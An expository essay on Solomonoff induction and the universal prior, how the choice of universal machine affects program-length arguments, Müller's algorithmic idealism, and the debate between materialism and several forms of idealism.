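Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit in a string, so we first have to turn observations into bits. In *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, Yudkowsky (2021) imagines a string containing everything a person's senses have taken in since before birth. This string would be very long. For comparison, a webcam that takes 60 pictures a second, each of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with 32 bits per pixel, produces about 4 billion bits a second.

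The next step is to choose a universal machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other given the right instructions. Each program for this machine counts as the hypothesis that the observed string will match the program's output. No program may be the beginning of a longer one, so the machine can always detect where a program ends.

A program of n bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. This is the probability of producing the program by tossing a fair coin once for each bit, so each additional bit halves the weight. As data arrive, we delete the programs whose output contradicts the data. The rest keep their weights, and the probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the remaining weight on programs that output 1 next.

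A universal machine has infinitely many programs, but a toy machine with four is enough to show the procedure:

| Program | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 010101… |
| 10 | 1/4 | 011011… |
| 110 | 1/8 | 010101… |
| 111 | 1/8 | 000000… |

Suppose the first two bits of data are 01. They rule out program 111 and leave the other three, with a total weight of 7/8. Programs 0 and 110 both output 0 next and have a combined weight of 5/8, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 5/8 divided by 7/8, or 5/7. If it is 0, program 10 is ruled out too. The odds between programs 0 and 110 are then 4 to 1, and further data will not change them because the two programs always give the same output.

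In the notation of *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025), the universal prior is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p for which U(p) = x*

Here x is the string observed so far, U is the universal machine, p is a program, |p| is its length in bits and U(p) is its output. The expression x* stands for any string that begins with x. The probability that the next symbol is a, given x, is

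P(a | x) = P(xa) / P(x)

where xa is x followed by a. In the toy example P(01) is 7/8 and P(010) is 5/8, which again gives 5/7.

Nobody can carry out the full calculation, because some programs run for ever without printing another bit, and no general method can distinguish them from slow programs. Programs that never print another bit can also make the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, so mathematicians often rescale the probabilities.

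The method is attractive because it is reliable. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that if a computable process generates the bits, the predictions will converge with probability 1 on that process's probabilities. A process is computable if some program could calculate its probabilities, so coin tossing counts as well as fixed patterns.

### Two programs with the same output

Suppose that program A is 1,000 bits long, program B is 1,010 bits long, and they output the same string for ever. The ratio of their weights is

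2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ / 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

The odds therefore start at 1,024 to 1 in favour of A. Any observation that contradicts one program also contradicts the other, so the odds stay the same until an observation rules out both. If observations rule out every other program, A ends with a credence of about 0.999 and B with about 0.001.

But predictions depend only on the total weight of the programs that agree about the next bit. Swapping the two weights would leave the probability of every future observation unchanged, so successful predictions cannot show that A deserved the larger weight.

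A philosophical hypothesis may also correspond to more than one program. Suppose A is the only program that fits one hypothesis, but 2,000 different programs of 1,010 bits fit its rival. Each of those programs has 1/1,024 of A's weight, so together they give the rival nearly twice the weight of the first hypothesis. Comparing only the shortest program for each hypothesis would then rank them in the wrong order.

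### Why the choice of machine matters

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Call the machine in the example U. Another machine, V, could have both U and program B built into it. If the first bit of V's input is 0, V runs B. If the first bit is 1, V passes the rest of the input to U. V is universal because it can run everything that U can, using one extra bit. On V, program A takes 1,001 bits and B takes one, so the odds are now 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of B.

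A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue asks whether Solomonoff induction determines the prior probability that Canada will invade the United States. Another answers that it does, "up to a choice of universal Turing machine". For A and B, that choice determines which program is shorter.

Defenders of the method usually reply by citing the invariance theorem. One universal machine can imitate another by means of an interpreter, a fixed piece of code that goes in front of every program. The shortest program for a string on U is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest one on V, where c is the length of the interpreter and is the same for all strings. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the corresponding result for probabilities:

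M(y) ≥ 2^(−ℓ) × P_T(y)

Here M(y) is the universal prior of a string y, P_T(y) is the probability that machine T outputs a string beginning with y when given random input, and ℓ is the length of the code that describes T. If that code is 100 bits long, M(y) is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times P_T(y) for every string y.

A constant of 100 bits hardly matters when the shortest program for a string has billions of bits, but it can reverse the ranking of two hypotheses that differ by ten bits. If the interpreter in each direction is 100 bits long, changing machines could turn A's ten-bit advantage into a disadvantage of up to 190 bits. Only an advantage of more than 200 bits would be certain to survive the change.

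Data can make up for a bad choice of machine if the hypotheses predict different things. Suppose V's owner starts with odds of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 against a true hypothesis, and each observation is twice as probable under that hypothesis as under its rival. A thousand observations bring the odds to even, and ten more bring them to 1,024 to 1 in favour of the true hypothesis. The owners of U and V will therefore probably end up making nearly the same predictions, but no data will make them agree about A and B.

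Even for prediction, the guarantee applies only in the long run. Sterkenburg points out that for any string, one can choose two machines that assign it probabilities differing by as large a factor as one likes. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a result by Jan Leike and Hutter that any way of acting, in any environment, is the best one under some universal machine. They also proved that mixing a universal prior with any prior from a very broad class gives another universal prior. A believer in B could therefore put 99 per cent of her credence on B's output, spread the rest as Solomonoff recommends, and still have a universal prior.

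To reject V as rigged and use only natural machines, we would have to say which machines are natural. If natural means simple, we would need a notion of simplicity that does not come from program length. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone could instead agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people make because they expect others to make it. This would keep the constants small and let people compare their calculations, but it would not show that hypotheses with short programs on that machine are more likely to be true.

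### Whether the universal prior justifies Ockham's razor

Solomonoff induction favours short programs and is reliable, but Sterkenburg argues that we should not conclude that it is reliable because it favours short programs. He measures how badly a forecaster does by her loss, which is −log₂ q when she gives probability q to the bit that appears. Her loss is one bit if q is 1/2 and zero if q is 1.

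Suppose she combines many hypotheses and gives one of them a starting weight of w. Her combined forecast always gives the data at least w times the probability that this hypothesis gives them, so her total loss exceeds the hypothesis's loss by at most −log₂ w bits, however long the string. With a weight of 1/1,024, her loss is at most ten bits greater.

The proof doesn't require short programs to have large weights. She could give a complicated hypothesis a weight of 1/2 and a simple one 1/1,024, and she would still converge on the truth if either was correct. The method is reliable because it includes every computable hypothesis. Sterkenburg adds that the priors in Solomonoff's class have several equivalent descriptions. One can produce all these priors by combining hypotheses with any computable weights that leave none out, or by choosing programs with a weighted coin instead of a fair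 one. A theorem about losses also couldn't favour A over B, since their losses are always the same.

The method also relies on the substantial assumption that the process behind our experience is computable. No method that people could actually use is as reliable. Sterkenburg gives a short proof of this, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also produce a string that the predictor will never learn to predict, by choosing at each step a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The proof doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction, but only because no computer can run it.

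In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that defenders cannot answer both the problem of the machine and the problem of computability. They answer the first by saying that predictions from different machines converge, and the second by saying that a computer can approximate the ideal. But different approximations do not always converge, so anyone who relies on them faces the first problem again. Sterkenburg similarly objects that the advice to approximate the ideal rules out no computable predictor, because each one counts as an approximation on some universal machine.

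A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue defends a more modest rule. If we can tell which of two explanations of the same data would make the shorter program, we should prefer that one, because such rules have worked well. This is reasonable in science, where the rule can succeed or fail, but its record there gives little support for using it on choices nobody can test, such as the one between A and B.

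### What a program is a hypothesis about

So far A and B have been programs that output bits. To apply the method to materialism, idealism or the simulation hypothesis, we also have to know which claim about reality a program represents.

One answer is that a program describes a world. A program that only simulated the laws of physics would not predict what the woman at the table will see, because the simulated universe would also contain billions of other people and vast empty space. The program also has to find her and convert the state of her brain into the right string of bits. McQueen and Müller (*Realism about the external world*, 2026) call this part of the program a pointer and compare it to a mechanism that tracks someone's brain inside the galaxy for several years.

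The pointer adds to the program's length. Picking one of N equally accessible places takes log₂ N bits, so picking one of eight billion people takes about 33 bits. Picking a cubic metre in the observable universe takes about 268 bits, and picking a second since the Big Bang takes another 59. A shorter description might be enough to find the person, but the program would still need a rule for turning brain states into experiences, and nobody knows how long that rule would be.

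The length of the pointer can change which hypothesis has the shortest program. Suppose one world needs 600 bits for its laws and 400 to locate the observer, while another needs 650 and 300. The first has simpler laws, but the second has a program 50 bits shorter. Similarly, a theory on which every quantum outcome occurs doesn't need bits to record the outcomes, but it does need bits to locate the observer's branch.

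The other answer is that a program only generates experiences. On this reading, the simulated galaxy in A is just a step in a calculation, like the invisible sphere of stars a navigator uses. A program that produced the woman's experiences without simulating a galaxy would do equally well, and would have more weight if it was shorter. LessWrong users have argued about what this means for solipsism.

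The second reading leads to a serious objection to using program length in metaphysics. A program outputs a string of bits, and nothing in the string indicates whether it comes from matter or from mind. Suppose A calculates the positions of particles. A materialist can say that it describes physical particles, and a realist idealist can say that it describes something mental with the same structure. Both have the same 1,000-bit program. The idealist could add a ten-bit comment meaning "all this is mental", which the machine would ignore. But the materialist could add a comment too, and it would be absurd for the odds to depend on which of them wrote one.

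The best reply is that programs with the same output can differ in how they calculate it. One program may keep a record of the craters on the far side of the moon, while another stores nothing that its observer never sees. A third may simulate a computer that simulates the craters. We could treat each program as the hypothesis that something exists with the structure of its calculation. The three programs would then describe an external world, a world that contains only what the observer experiences, and a simulation running in a larger world.

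This rule makes program length relevant to solipsism and to simulation hypotheses. It does not help us choose between materialism and realist idealism, because both attribute the same structure to the world. The rule is also an extra assumption, since Solomonoff's theorem guarantees that the predictions converge on the right probabilities, but not that the calculation behind them resembles the world. If a short calculation generated our experiences by a method quite unlike physics, the universal prior would still favour it.

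### Müller's algorithmic idealism

The physicist Markus Müller does without a world behind the experiences. In *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), he tells the story of a dying patient who has paid a company to scan her brain and simulate her on a computer. She asks her doctor whether she will wake up in the simulation. The doctor replies that there is a human being now and there will be a computer running a simulation later, and that this is all there is to know. Müller thinks that her question must have an answer even though physics does not supply it. He therefore starts from what an agent should expect to experience next, and he makes two postulates:

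1. At any moment an agent is a "self state", an abstract pattern that includes its unconscious memories as well as its experiences. This pattern determines everything there is to say about the agent's past and future.
2. An agent in one self state will next be in another, and which one is a matter of chance. The probability of each is whatever a universal method of induction would calculate from the present self state.

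On this view the patient has no location in any world. Her brain and the computer may both represent her pattern, but she is neither of them, just as the number five is not the fingers of a particular hand. McQueen and Müller treat the theory as a variant of idealism because self states are abstract patterns that are fundamental and do not depend on a physical world. Despite its name, the theory does not claim that everything is fundamentally mental, since many self states are not conscious.

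To prove anything from the postulates, we first need to state them mathematically. In the simplest version, the bit model, a self state x is a finite string of bits that grows by one bit at a time. The next bit is b with probability P(b | x), which comes from a rescaled universal prior. Solomonoff proposed these probabilities as a guide to credence, whereas Müller takes them to be objective chances. He counts a statement as a prediction only if it holds no matter which universal machine defines the prior. He admits the model is unrealistic, because its agents never forget anything, and he is working on one that allows forgetting.

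In 2020 Müller proved a theorem about how an external world could seem to emerge. Let μ be any computable process that generates strings of bits, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program for it. Then, with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)),

P(b | x) − μ(b | x) → 0 as x grows longer

The process μ might be a universe with simple laws, together with a pointer to one brain in it. If the agent's chances converge on μ, her experience will continue as if she were that brain, even though the theory does not posit such a universe. The shorter the program for μ, the higher the minimum probability of this convergence. Müller therefore thinks his theory predicts a world with simple laws, whereas ordinary physics assumes one.

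The theorem guarantees each world only a minimum probability, which is about 1 in 10³⁰¹ for a world whose program takes 1,000 bits. This minimum alone does not show that worlds with simple laws together have most of the probability. A ten-bit difference in program length between two worlds is also not a prediction of the theory, because a different machine could reverse it.

Müller also has to show that the theory agrees with physics. If physical processes are computable, Solomonoff's theorem implies that the chances in the bit model converge on the ones that physicists calculate. Computability is a further assumption, although many physicists would grant it. It is less settled whether the theory agrees with quantum mechanics, to which *Algorithmic Idealism III* (2025) applies the approach. Müller's own result reproduces one of the strange quantum correlations, but he calls it preliminary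 because it needs too many assumptions.

A theory that starts from one agent's experience looks solipsistic. Müller answers this objection by comparing two probabilities. Suppose the woman at the table expects to see her friend watching the sun rise tomorrow. The third-person probability is the chance that the friend's brain, as part of the woman's apparent world, will register a sunrise. The first-person probability is the chance that the friend's own self state will come to register one. In physics these are the same by definition, but in Müller's theory they could differ. He proved for the bit model that they converge as the friend's self state gains information. He argues that they nearly coincide for the people we normally meet, because a brain holds enough information for the world around it to be inferred by induction.

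If a self state contains too little information about the world around it, the probabilities can differ. Müller calls the result a probabilistic changeling. The woman would then be watching her friend's body do something that the friend, from her own point of view, had almost no chance of experiencing.

### Boltzmann brains and simulations

Some models of the universe predict that it will last so long that particles will occasionally come together by chance to form a brain with false memories of a life on Earth. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains. If they vastly outnumber ordinary brains, it seems we should each believe we are one. But then we should also distrust our memories of physics, which were our reason for believing in Boltzmann brains.

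Müller rejects the first step. In his view, a person whose pattern occurs in both kinds of brain is neither of them, so she cannot ask which one she is, only what will happen next. Life on earth continues for an ordinary brain, while the scene dissolves into radiation for a Boltzmann brain. Induction from a pattern full of orderly memories favours more order, however many Boltzmann brains there are. Müller has worked this out mathematically for the bit model.

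Each particular burst of noise is very improbable, but there are many possible bursts, so we need to consider their total probability. A program that generates an orderly life and then switches to noise has to specify when to switch. If the life so far contains 10¹⁵ bits, specifying the present moment usually takes about 50 bits, which reduces the program's weight by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The total probability of noise in the next moment is therefore very low.

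Müller treats simulations the same way, although he says this case still needs a rigorous proof. He denies that someone is probably simulated just because most beings like her are. In his view, she can expect her experience to continue as usual, and can expect that no face will replace the moon and announce that it created her.

If nobody outside the simulation ever interferes with it, Müller thinks there is no fact about whether she is in it or in an unsimulated world with the same laws. His method of induction cannot distinguish between worlds that lead to the same predictions. This resembles Carnap's verdict on the two geographers. But Müller's conclusion depends on the postulate that agents have no location, and does not follow from the universal prior alone. A realist who interprets programs as worlds could use the same prior and give the simulation a lower credence, provided that the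 outer world and its computer made the program longer.

Some consequences of Müller's postulates are hard to believe. Suppose someone runs an isolated simulation containing a woman called Charlie, then adds a giant pink rabbit wearing a spacesuit next to her house. Nothing in Charlie's self state made this likely. Müller concludes that Charlie, from her own point of view, will probably go on living in a world without the rabbit, while the startled figure on the screen is a changeling. He also concludes that switching off the simulation would not generally end her experiences. An opponent could treat these consequences as a reason to reject the postulates, but Müller thinks a theory's conflict with intuition is no evidence against it.

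### Whether the chances belong to anyone

McQueen and Müller wrote their paper as opponents, with McQueen defending an external physical world. McQueen's main objection is that the second postulate gives the chance that "you" will be in a certain state next without explaining what you are. In his thought experiment, surgeons divide a patient's brain and put each half in a new body. Under the theory, the patient has about a 1/2 chance of becoming each of the two people.

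If the patient is something more than her self states, she goes to only one body, and the other person seems to have nobody inside. If she is only a series of connected self states, something has to connect them. A materialist can say that a continuously existing brain does, but Müller's patterns have no location in space or time. Probabilities can't connect them either. If a self always moved to the most probable next state, nothing improbable could ever happen to it, and when the brain is divided, no single next state is the most probable.

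Müller replies that both people are conscious and that the theory needs no persisting self. It specifies what someone in the first state should expect, and he regards the question "what will happen to me next?" as basic. He compares this to quantum mechanics, which physicists use successfully without agreeing on what its probabilities mean. The comparison is only partly convincing, because physicists can check quantum probabilities by repeating an experiment and counting the results. No count could show that 1/2 was the correct probability in the case of the operation, since afterwards two people remember expecting 1/2, one having woken up in the left body and the other in the right, and an outside observer sees both outcomes.

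McQueen's second objection concerns Boltzmann brains. A self state includes information the agent is not conscious of. In one of Müller's examples, an insect's nervous system contains signs of the table's edge that the insect has not noticed, and these make a fall probable. A Boltzmann brain might likewise contain signs of the chaos around it, which would make its disintegration probable. Müller answers that the surroundings of nearly all such brains are random and therefore almost unrelated to the pattern inside, so the pattern does not indicate what will happen next. This is a good answer for typical Boltzmann brains, but some do contain such signs, and people cannot rule out such signs in their own self states because they cannot inspect the unconscious part.

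Even if algorithmic idealism and materialism predict the same results for every ordinary experiment, they may not be empirically equivalent. Müller thinks their predictions may differ about what someone will experience after being copied, after a simulation ends, or after death. Some versions of his theory imply that a dying person loses her memories and goes on to experience something else. Only she could observe this, and she might no longer remember the theory it would test.

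## Comparing materialism with idealism

Program length gives no reason to prefer materialism to an idealism that attributes the same structure to the world, so ranking them requires other grounds. The ranking also depends on the version of idealism. Chalmers reports that 4.3 per cent of the philosophers who answered a survey accepted idealism, but the question offered it as an alternative to realism. He thinks the familiar objections mostly concern versions on which the physical world depends on how things appear.

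### What keeps experience orderly

A woman lights a fire, goes out for three hours and comes back to ashes. Materialists say the wood kept burning while she was away. Idealists can say so too, but they disagree about what the burning consists in when nobody is in the room.

For Berkeley, the fire's existence while no one is in the room depends on God. Helen Yetter-Chappell's *Idealism and the Best of All (Subjectively Indistinguishable) Possible Worlds* mentions three interpretations of this: God might perceive the fire, think about it, or be ready to give the right perceptions to anyone who comes in.

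The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought of physical objects as permanent possibilities of sensation. On this view, the fire burns down in the empty room because anyone who had gone in would have seen it at a certain stage. Michael Pelczar defends a recent form of phenomenalism. According to Chalmers, Pelczar takes as basic the facts about what people would experience if they had certain other experiences.

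Bernardo Kastrup thinks there is a single cosmic mind. He compares individual people to the personalities of a patient with dissociative identity disorder, which seem to share one mind without having access to one another's thoughts. On his view, the fire is an event in the cosmic mind.

In *The view from everywhere* (2025), Yetter-Chappell proposes an idealism without God. She starts with Berkeley's God and removes his beliefs, desires, love and power, leaving only his sensory experiences. These include how each thing appears from every angle and to every kind of perceiver. A daffodil might look yellow to her, purple to someone who sees colours inverted, and striped with ultraviolet to a bee. The flower has all three colours, but each from a particular perspective, so they do not contradict one another. The relations that join sights and sounds into one person's experience also join all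 these experiences into a world, which she compares to a tapestry. When someone looks at the daffodil, a few threads of the tapestry also become part of that person's mind.

Chalmers contrasts realist idealism with anti-realist idealism, on which there is a fire if and only if things appear, or would appear, in the right way. Realist idealists say only that whatever has the structure of a fire is mental. They often start from the observation that physics describes what things do rather than what they are. For example, physicists define mass by how it resists acceleration and attracts other masses. They do not say what has these effects, so whatever does could be a kind of experience.

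| View | What happens in the empty room | What its defenders still have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Materialism | Wood combines with oxygen | Why some physical processes come with experience |
| Berkeley | God perceives the fire, thinks of it, or is ready to show it | Why God keeps to this order |
| Mill and Pelczar | It stays true that anyone who looked would see a fire | Why all these possible experiences fit together |
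| Kastrup | Something happens in a cosmic mind | How one mind can seem to be many |
| Yetter-Chappell | Experiences of the fire from every perspective continue | Why experiences form this pattern |

### Whether idealists need all the laws of physics

In a LessWrong debate about whether people underrate solipsism, one user argued that a solipsist who tried to predict her experiences would arrive at the same laws as a materialist, including her own version of quantum mechanics. She would differ only in calling the basic ingredient of the world mental and in saying that outside things don't exist, although she models them as if they did. The user thought solipsism was consistent and about as complex as materialism, but found it slightly more elegant to suppose that the things in the model exist.

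Another user replied that two theories can have equally complex rules for prediction even if one has a simpler ontology, or account of what exists. Idealists take mind to be fundamental, while materialists take it to be a complicated mechanism. This user concluded that idealism has the simpler ontology.

The two kinds of complexity are different, but the conclusion does not follow, because building complicated things out of simple ones does not make a theory more complicated. Chemists once had to treat dozens of elements as basic. The theory that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons is simpler, even though it makes gold a complicated arrangement of them. An idealist who treats a human mind as basic also has to treat its memories, moods and detailed field of vision as basic. She could instead start with very simple experiences belonging to particles, but she would then have to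 explain how these combine into a human mind. Chalmers thinks this is arguably the most serious problem for this form of idealism.

The first user's claim about laws is true of any idealist who wants to predict as well as a physicist, but some idealists need further laws. Yetter-Chappell thinks the tapestry contains experiences of molecules as well as experiences of yellow petals. The experiences of molecules don't guarantee the experiences of petals, so she adds laws by which the small-scale experiences produce the large-scale ones. She also adds laws connecting each person's brain, which is part of the tapestry, with that person's experiences. She compares both kinds of law to the ones dualists use to connect brain and mind.

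A materialist who thinks that an experience is a brain process needs no law to connect the two. But he still has to specify which process is the smell of smoke and which is the sight of flames, and a complete list of these identities might be as long as the dualist's list of laws. He clearly doesn't need the laws that Yetter-Chappell uses to get from molecules to petals, because on his view a petal is just its molecules.

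Whether idealists can have the same laws as materialists also depends on what a law is. Kodaj (2014), in *A defense of idealism*, considers David Lewis's theory that laws are the general truths in whichever summary of everything that happens best combines simplicity and strength. Materialists can summarise what particles do, whereas idealists can summarise experiences, for example by saying that people who observe radium later observe radon. Idealists have much less to summarise, since a few billion human lives contain far fewer events than the history of every particle. Kodaj replies that scientists discover laws only through observation, so the idealist's summary will include every law that anyone ever knows. He accepts that it will omit any laws about a substance in a remote part of the galaxy that never affects anything people observe.

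### A fire that burns down while nobody watches

The idealist's summary may still have to mention things that nobody perceives. Suppose the fire starts with 6 kilograms of wood and burns 2 kilograms an hour, so that 6 − 2t kilograms are left after t hours and only ashes remain after three hours. The physical law applies at every moment, whether or not anyone is looking. A law of experience has to relate one observation to the next. It might be that anyone who sees 6 kilograms of wood on fire, and looks again t hours later, will see 6 − 2t kilograms.

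This works as long as fires that look alike burn alike. But two fires can look the same at noon and different at one o'clock because the logs in one are damp inside. In that case, what the woman sees at noon does not determine what she will see at one. Her earlier experiences may not determine it either, since the logs might have got wet under a leaking roof while she was away.

A solipsist could attribute the difference to chance, but then it would be a coincidence that the slow fires also hiss and that logs from the same pile feel damp when she splits them. She could instead list every possible history of her experience and specify what follows each one. But even if she only ever noticed whether there were flames or ashes, a hundred looks would allow 2¹⁰⁰ histories, or about 10³⁰. Her most practical option is to assign each log a number for its dampness and do the same calculations as a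 physicist, while treating the number as an aid to calculation and denying that the calculations describe anything.

For a phenomenalist, to say that the log is damp inside is to say that anyone who split it would feel moisture. Her laws can connect this possible experience with the possible experience of seeing a slow fire, without mentioning matter. But she needs a fact of this kind for every fact the materialist has about the inside of a log. Laws of experience can therefore leave out matter, but to be short and accurate they must refer to something that nobody perceives.

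Kodaj asks what makes such facts true. One suggestion is that earlier experiences and the laws together determine what people would see now. This could work for the fire, because the woman saw it being lit. It might also work for a fire she never saw, if she saw smoke in the distance. It does not work for planets that nobody has observed, unless they too have affected someone's experience.

The distant past is also a difficulty for idealism. If a brontosaur grazed 150 million years ago where Big Ben now stands, an idealist might say that the laws, projected backwards from the start of human history, imply that a visitor would have seen it. But the projection relies on buried bones that nobody has dug up, so it assumes that idealism can already account for unobserved things in the present. And if the laws involve chance, different pasts could have led to the same present, so the projection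 would make the brontosaur only probable.

An idealist who denies that the past was real holds a view close to that of the naturalist Philip Gosse. In 1857 Gosse suggested that God gave Adam a navel, although Adam had no mother, so that his body would fit the natural order. The idealist's view would be a sceptical hypothesis about nearly all of history, even if it predicted every fossil.

Kodaj concludes that idealists should believe in a God who has a complete conception of the physical world and is ready to show people the relevant part of it. Yetter-Chappell's tapestry could serve the same purpose, because it contains actual experiences of the brontosaur and the damp log. Both proposals add something that exists whether or not any human is looking, and this also affects which arguments count against them.

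### Which arguments against scepticism apply to idealism

Chalmers's main objection to phenomenalism is that it leaves the order in experience unexplained. A table looks one way from the door, another from the window, and much the same tomorrow. Most people would say that one table causes all these experiences. A phenomenalist who thinks the table consists of possible experiences cannot also say that it causes them. If nothing else causes them, she must accept an enormous number of facts that have no further explanation but happen to fit together.

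According to Chalmers, Pelczar replies that a relatively small group of these facts, amounting to the laws of nature and the initial conditions, makes all the others true. Chalmers answers that even this group is huge, because it includes the fact that the laws seem to hold wherever anyone looks. Pelczar concedes that his view's complexity is a disadvantage, but thinks that views with a separate world behind experience have worse problems.

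Russell's cat and the shadows in Reichenbach's cube illustrate the same objection to solipsism, that it leaves the order in experience unexplained. The objection also applies to phenomenalism if it posits nothing behind experience. It does not apply to Berkeley, Kastrup or Yetter-Chappell, who each posit something outside human minds that could explain the order. Schwitzgebel and Moore's experiments don't count against these views either, since a cosmic mind might well be better than Schwitzgebel at finding primes.

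Huemer's argument also applies to idealism and materialism. Neither the bare claim that our experience comes from God or a cosmic mind nor the bare claim that everything is physical gives us much reason to expect a fire to behave in an orderly way. To use the argument against idealism, a materialist has to add that matter is more likely than mind to obey simple laws.

He could point out that human thoughts wander and dreams make little sense. An idealist could answer that the experiences underlying physics need not resemble human thought. Nobody has a sample of cosmic minds to study, and an estimate based on human minds is very uncertain.

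Vogel argued that a computer needs an extra rule to make its stored locations behave like real ones. An idealist faces the same objection if God merely keeps a list of coordinates. Yetter-Chappell avoids it because she takes the real spatial relations to be those in the tapestry, which are of the same kind as the relations in a person's visual experience, where one thing appears above or behind another. The problem is harder for an idealist who starts from the minds of particles. Chalmers finds it very hard to see what relation between two separate minds could play the role of distance.

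Some philosophers think matter explains the laws themselves. Kodaj discusses an argument from J. L. Mackie, which he illustrates with a ball of 1 kilogram placed one metre from a ball of m kilograms. In Newton's theory the force between them is Gm, where G is the gravitational constant. This formula covers infinitely many cases, one for every value of m. If the first ball has a real property, its mass, that responds to other masses in a fixed way, there is one thing to explain instead of infinitely many. This is a good argument against a phenomenalist who treats each case as a separate fact about possible experiences. It does not help against a realist idealist, who agrees that the ball has such a property but thinks the property is mental.

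A critic of Yetter-Chappell might still ask why the experiences in the tapestry form this particular pattern. The laws describe how the tapestry changes, but they don't explain why the orange of a flame belongs with its heat rather than with the cold of a distant pond. Materialism has a similar gap, because the laws of physics don't explain how matter was first arranged. The gap in Yetter-Chappell's theory is somewhat larger, because it needs a separate relation to bind the flame's colour to its heat and materialism does not.

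### Whether the existence of experience is evidence

Materialists can explain why the woman pulls her hand away from the fire and says that it hurts, but they find it much harder to explain why it feels like anything. This is the hard problem of consciousness. The LessWrong debate began with a post that concluded that materialism is not as far ahead of solipsism as most people think. Materialists have to assume that physical things somehow give rise to experience, while solipsists have trouble explaining the structure of experience and the people in it who seem so similar to them.

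We can illustrate what this conclusion requires with invented numbers. Suppose that the two views start with equal credence, and that under materialism the probability that experience exists is 0.1 and the probability that it is orderly, if it exists, is 0.5. Materialism then gives orderly experience a probability of 0.05. Solipsism guarantees experience, so we need only the probability that the experience is orderly. If that is 0.05, the odds stay even. If it is 0.001, materialism is ahead by 50 to 1. The post gave no numbers, and one commenter thought that orderly experiences were a vanishingly small part of what a solipsist might have experienced.

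Another commenter asked what it would mean to update on not having experiences, since nobody could notice that they had none. The post's author accepted the point and agreed that only particular kinds of experience could favour one theory over another.

This concession was unnecessary. Suppose a surgeon tosses a coin to choose between two operations. Nine patients in ten wake up after the first, and one in ten after the second. A patient who wakes up should think it nine times as probable that she had the first operation as the second, even though she could not have noticed failing to wake. An outcome can be more probable on one hypothesis than on another even if it is the only outcome that someone could observe.

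The patient, however, existed before the operation and could have looked up the survival rates. Nobody has ever wondered whether experience would turn out to exist. To treat experience as evidence, a person has to set aside her knowledge that it exists and ask how probable it would be if materialism were true. Scientists do something similar when they test a new theory against old facts. Astronomers, for example, counted the long-known deviation in Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity. But they could calculate what the theory implied about the orbit, whereas nobody can calculate how probable experience is given only the physical facts.

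Materialists may also deny that there is anything extra to explain. One LessWrong user suggested that the only evidence is people's belief that they are conscious, which brain processes can explain. Another imagined scanning a philosopher's brain and predicting every word she says about consciousness. If she really knew something about her experience, the scan should show how she came to know it.

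Some materialists deny that we have felt experiences. An opponent compared this with the claim that the Devil planted fossils to mislead us, since both dismiss awkward evidence as a delusion. A better objection is that people believe in physics because of what they have observed, so someone who doubts that he has experiences needs another account of what physics explains. He could say that it explains instrument readings, and he can consistently hold that there are observations without anything felt. But the felt heat of a fire seems more certain than any theory that would lead someone to deny it.

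### What a missing explanation shows

A materialist who accepts that the heat is real can say that science has not explained it yet, and that an explanation may exist even if it is very hard to find. One commenter compared the brain to a laptop. Someone who knew nothing about electricity would have no idea how a laptop could produce correct mathematical proofs, but would be wrong to conclude that the laptop was not a physical device.

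Another user replied that the longer people search without success, the less likely it becomes that there is anything to find. Both users are right, and how much less likely it becomes depends on how hard the search is. Suppose people had a 5 per cent chance of finding a materialist explanation by now if one exists. They would then have a 95 per cent chance of failing if it exists and would be certain to fail if it does not, so their failure lowers the odds that it exists by only a twentieth. If they had an 80 per cent chance of finding it, their failure lowers the odds to a fifth of what they were. Since scientists still understand the brain poorly, 5 per cent is closer to the truth than 80 per cent.

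Some philosophers make the stronger claim that no description of how matter is arranged could ever let someone deduce what an experience is like, however long people search. A complete description of a laptop's circuits, by contrast, would be enough to work out which proofs it prints. If experience is different in principle, more neuroscience will not help. Many materialists answer that the experience and the brain process are one thing described in two ways, and that people can discover this without deducing one description from the other. So the missing explanation lowers the likelihood of materialism for someone who thinks that the deduction is impossible and that materialism requires it. For others, it is mostly a sign that not enough is known yet.

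Most idealists cannot claim that their view makes human experience certain. Chalmers says one can argue that we can conceive of a cosmic mind, with all its experiences, in a universe without separate people. If so, Kastrup has to explain why separate people exist, just as a materialist has to explain why brains come with experience.

Kastrup's comparison with dissociative identity disorder suggests an answer, but if each of us is really the cosmic mind, then the woman by the fire is also having the experiences of everyone else on earth and cannot tell. Chalmers considers the view coherent but points out that it makes people almost completely wrong about their own consciousness. This is a problem for idealists because their case relies on how well people know their own minds. Yetter-Chappell instead uses laws to connect brains with human experience. Her view does not have to explain how experience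 arises from something that has none, but it does not explain why those laws hold.

### Kastrup's argument from parsimony

Kastrup thinks idealism has a simpler starting point. In *Conflating Abstraction with Empirical Observation*, he rejects the common assumption that explaining matter in terms of mind is equivalent to explaining mind in terms of matter. He argues that we know experience directly but only infer that matter exists outside all minds, to explain patterns in our experience. Each such step away from experience makes us less confident, so he thinks we should take one only if we cannot explain our observations without it.

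He illustrates the drawback with the theory that the world consists of pure information, with nothing for the information to be about. He compares this to the grin left after the Cheshire Cat vanishes. He thinks a materialist who finds the theory absurd because it treats an abstraction as the foundation of everything should have the same doubts about matter.

Kastrup also considers an illusion in which two squares of the same shade on a chequerboard look different. He argues that it doesn't show perception to be less trustworthy than theory, because people correct the mistake through further experience, by moving one square next to the other and looking again.

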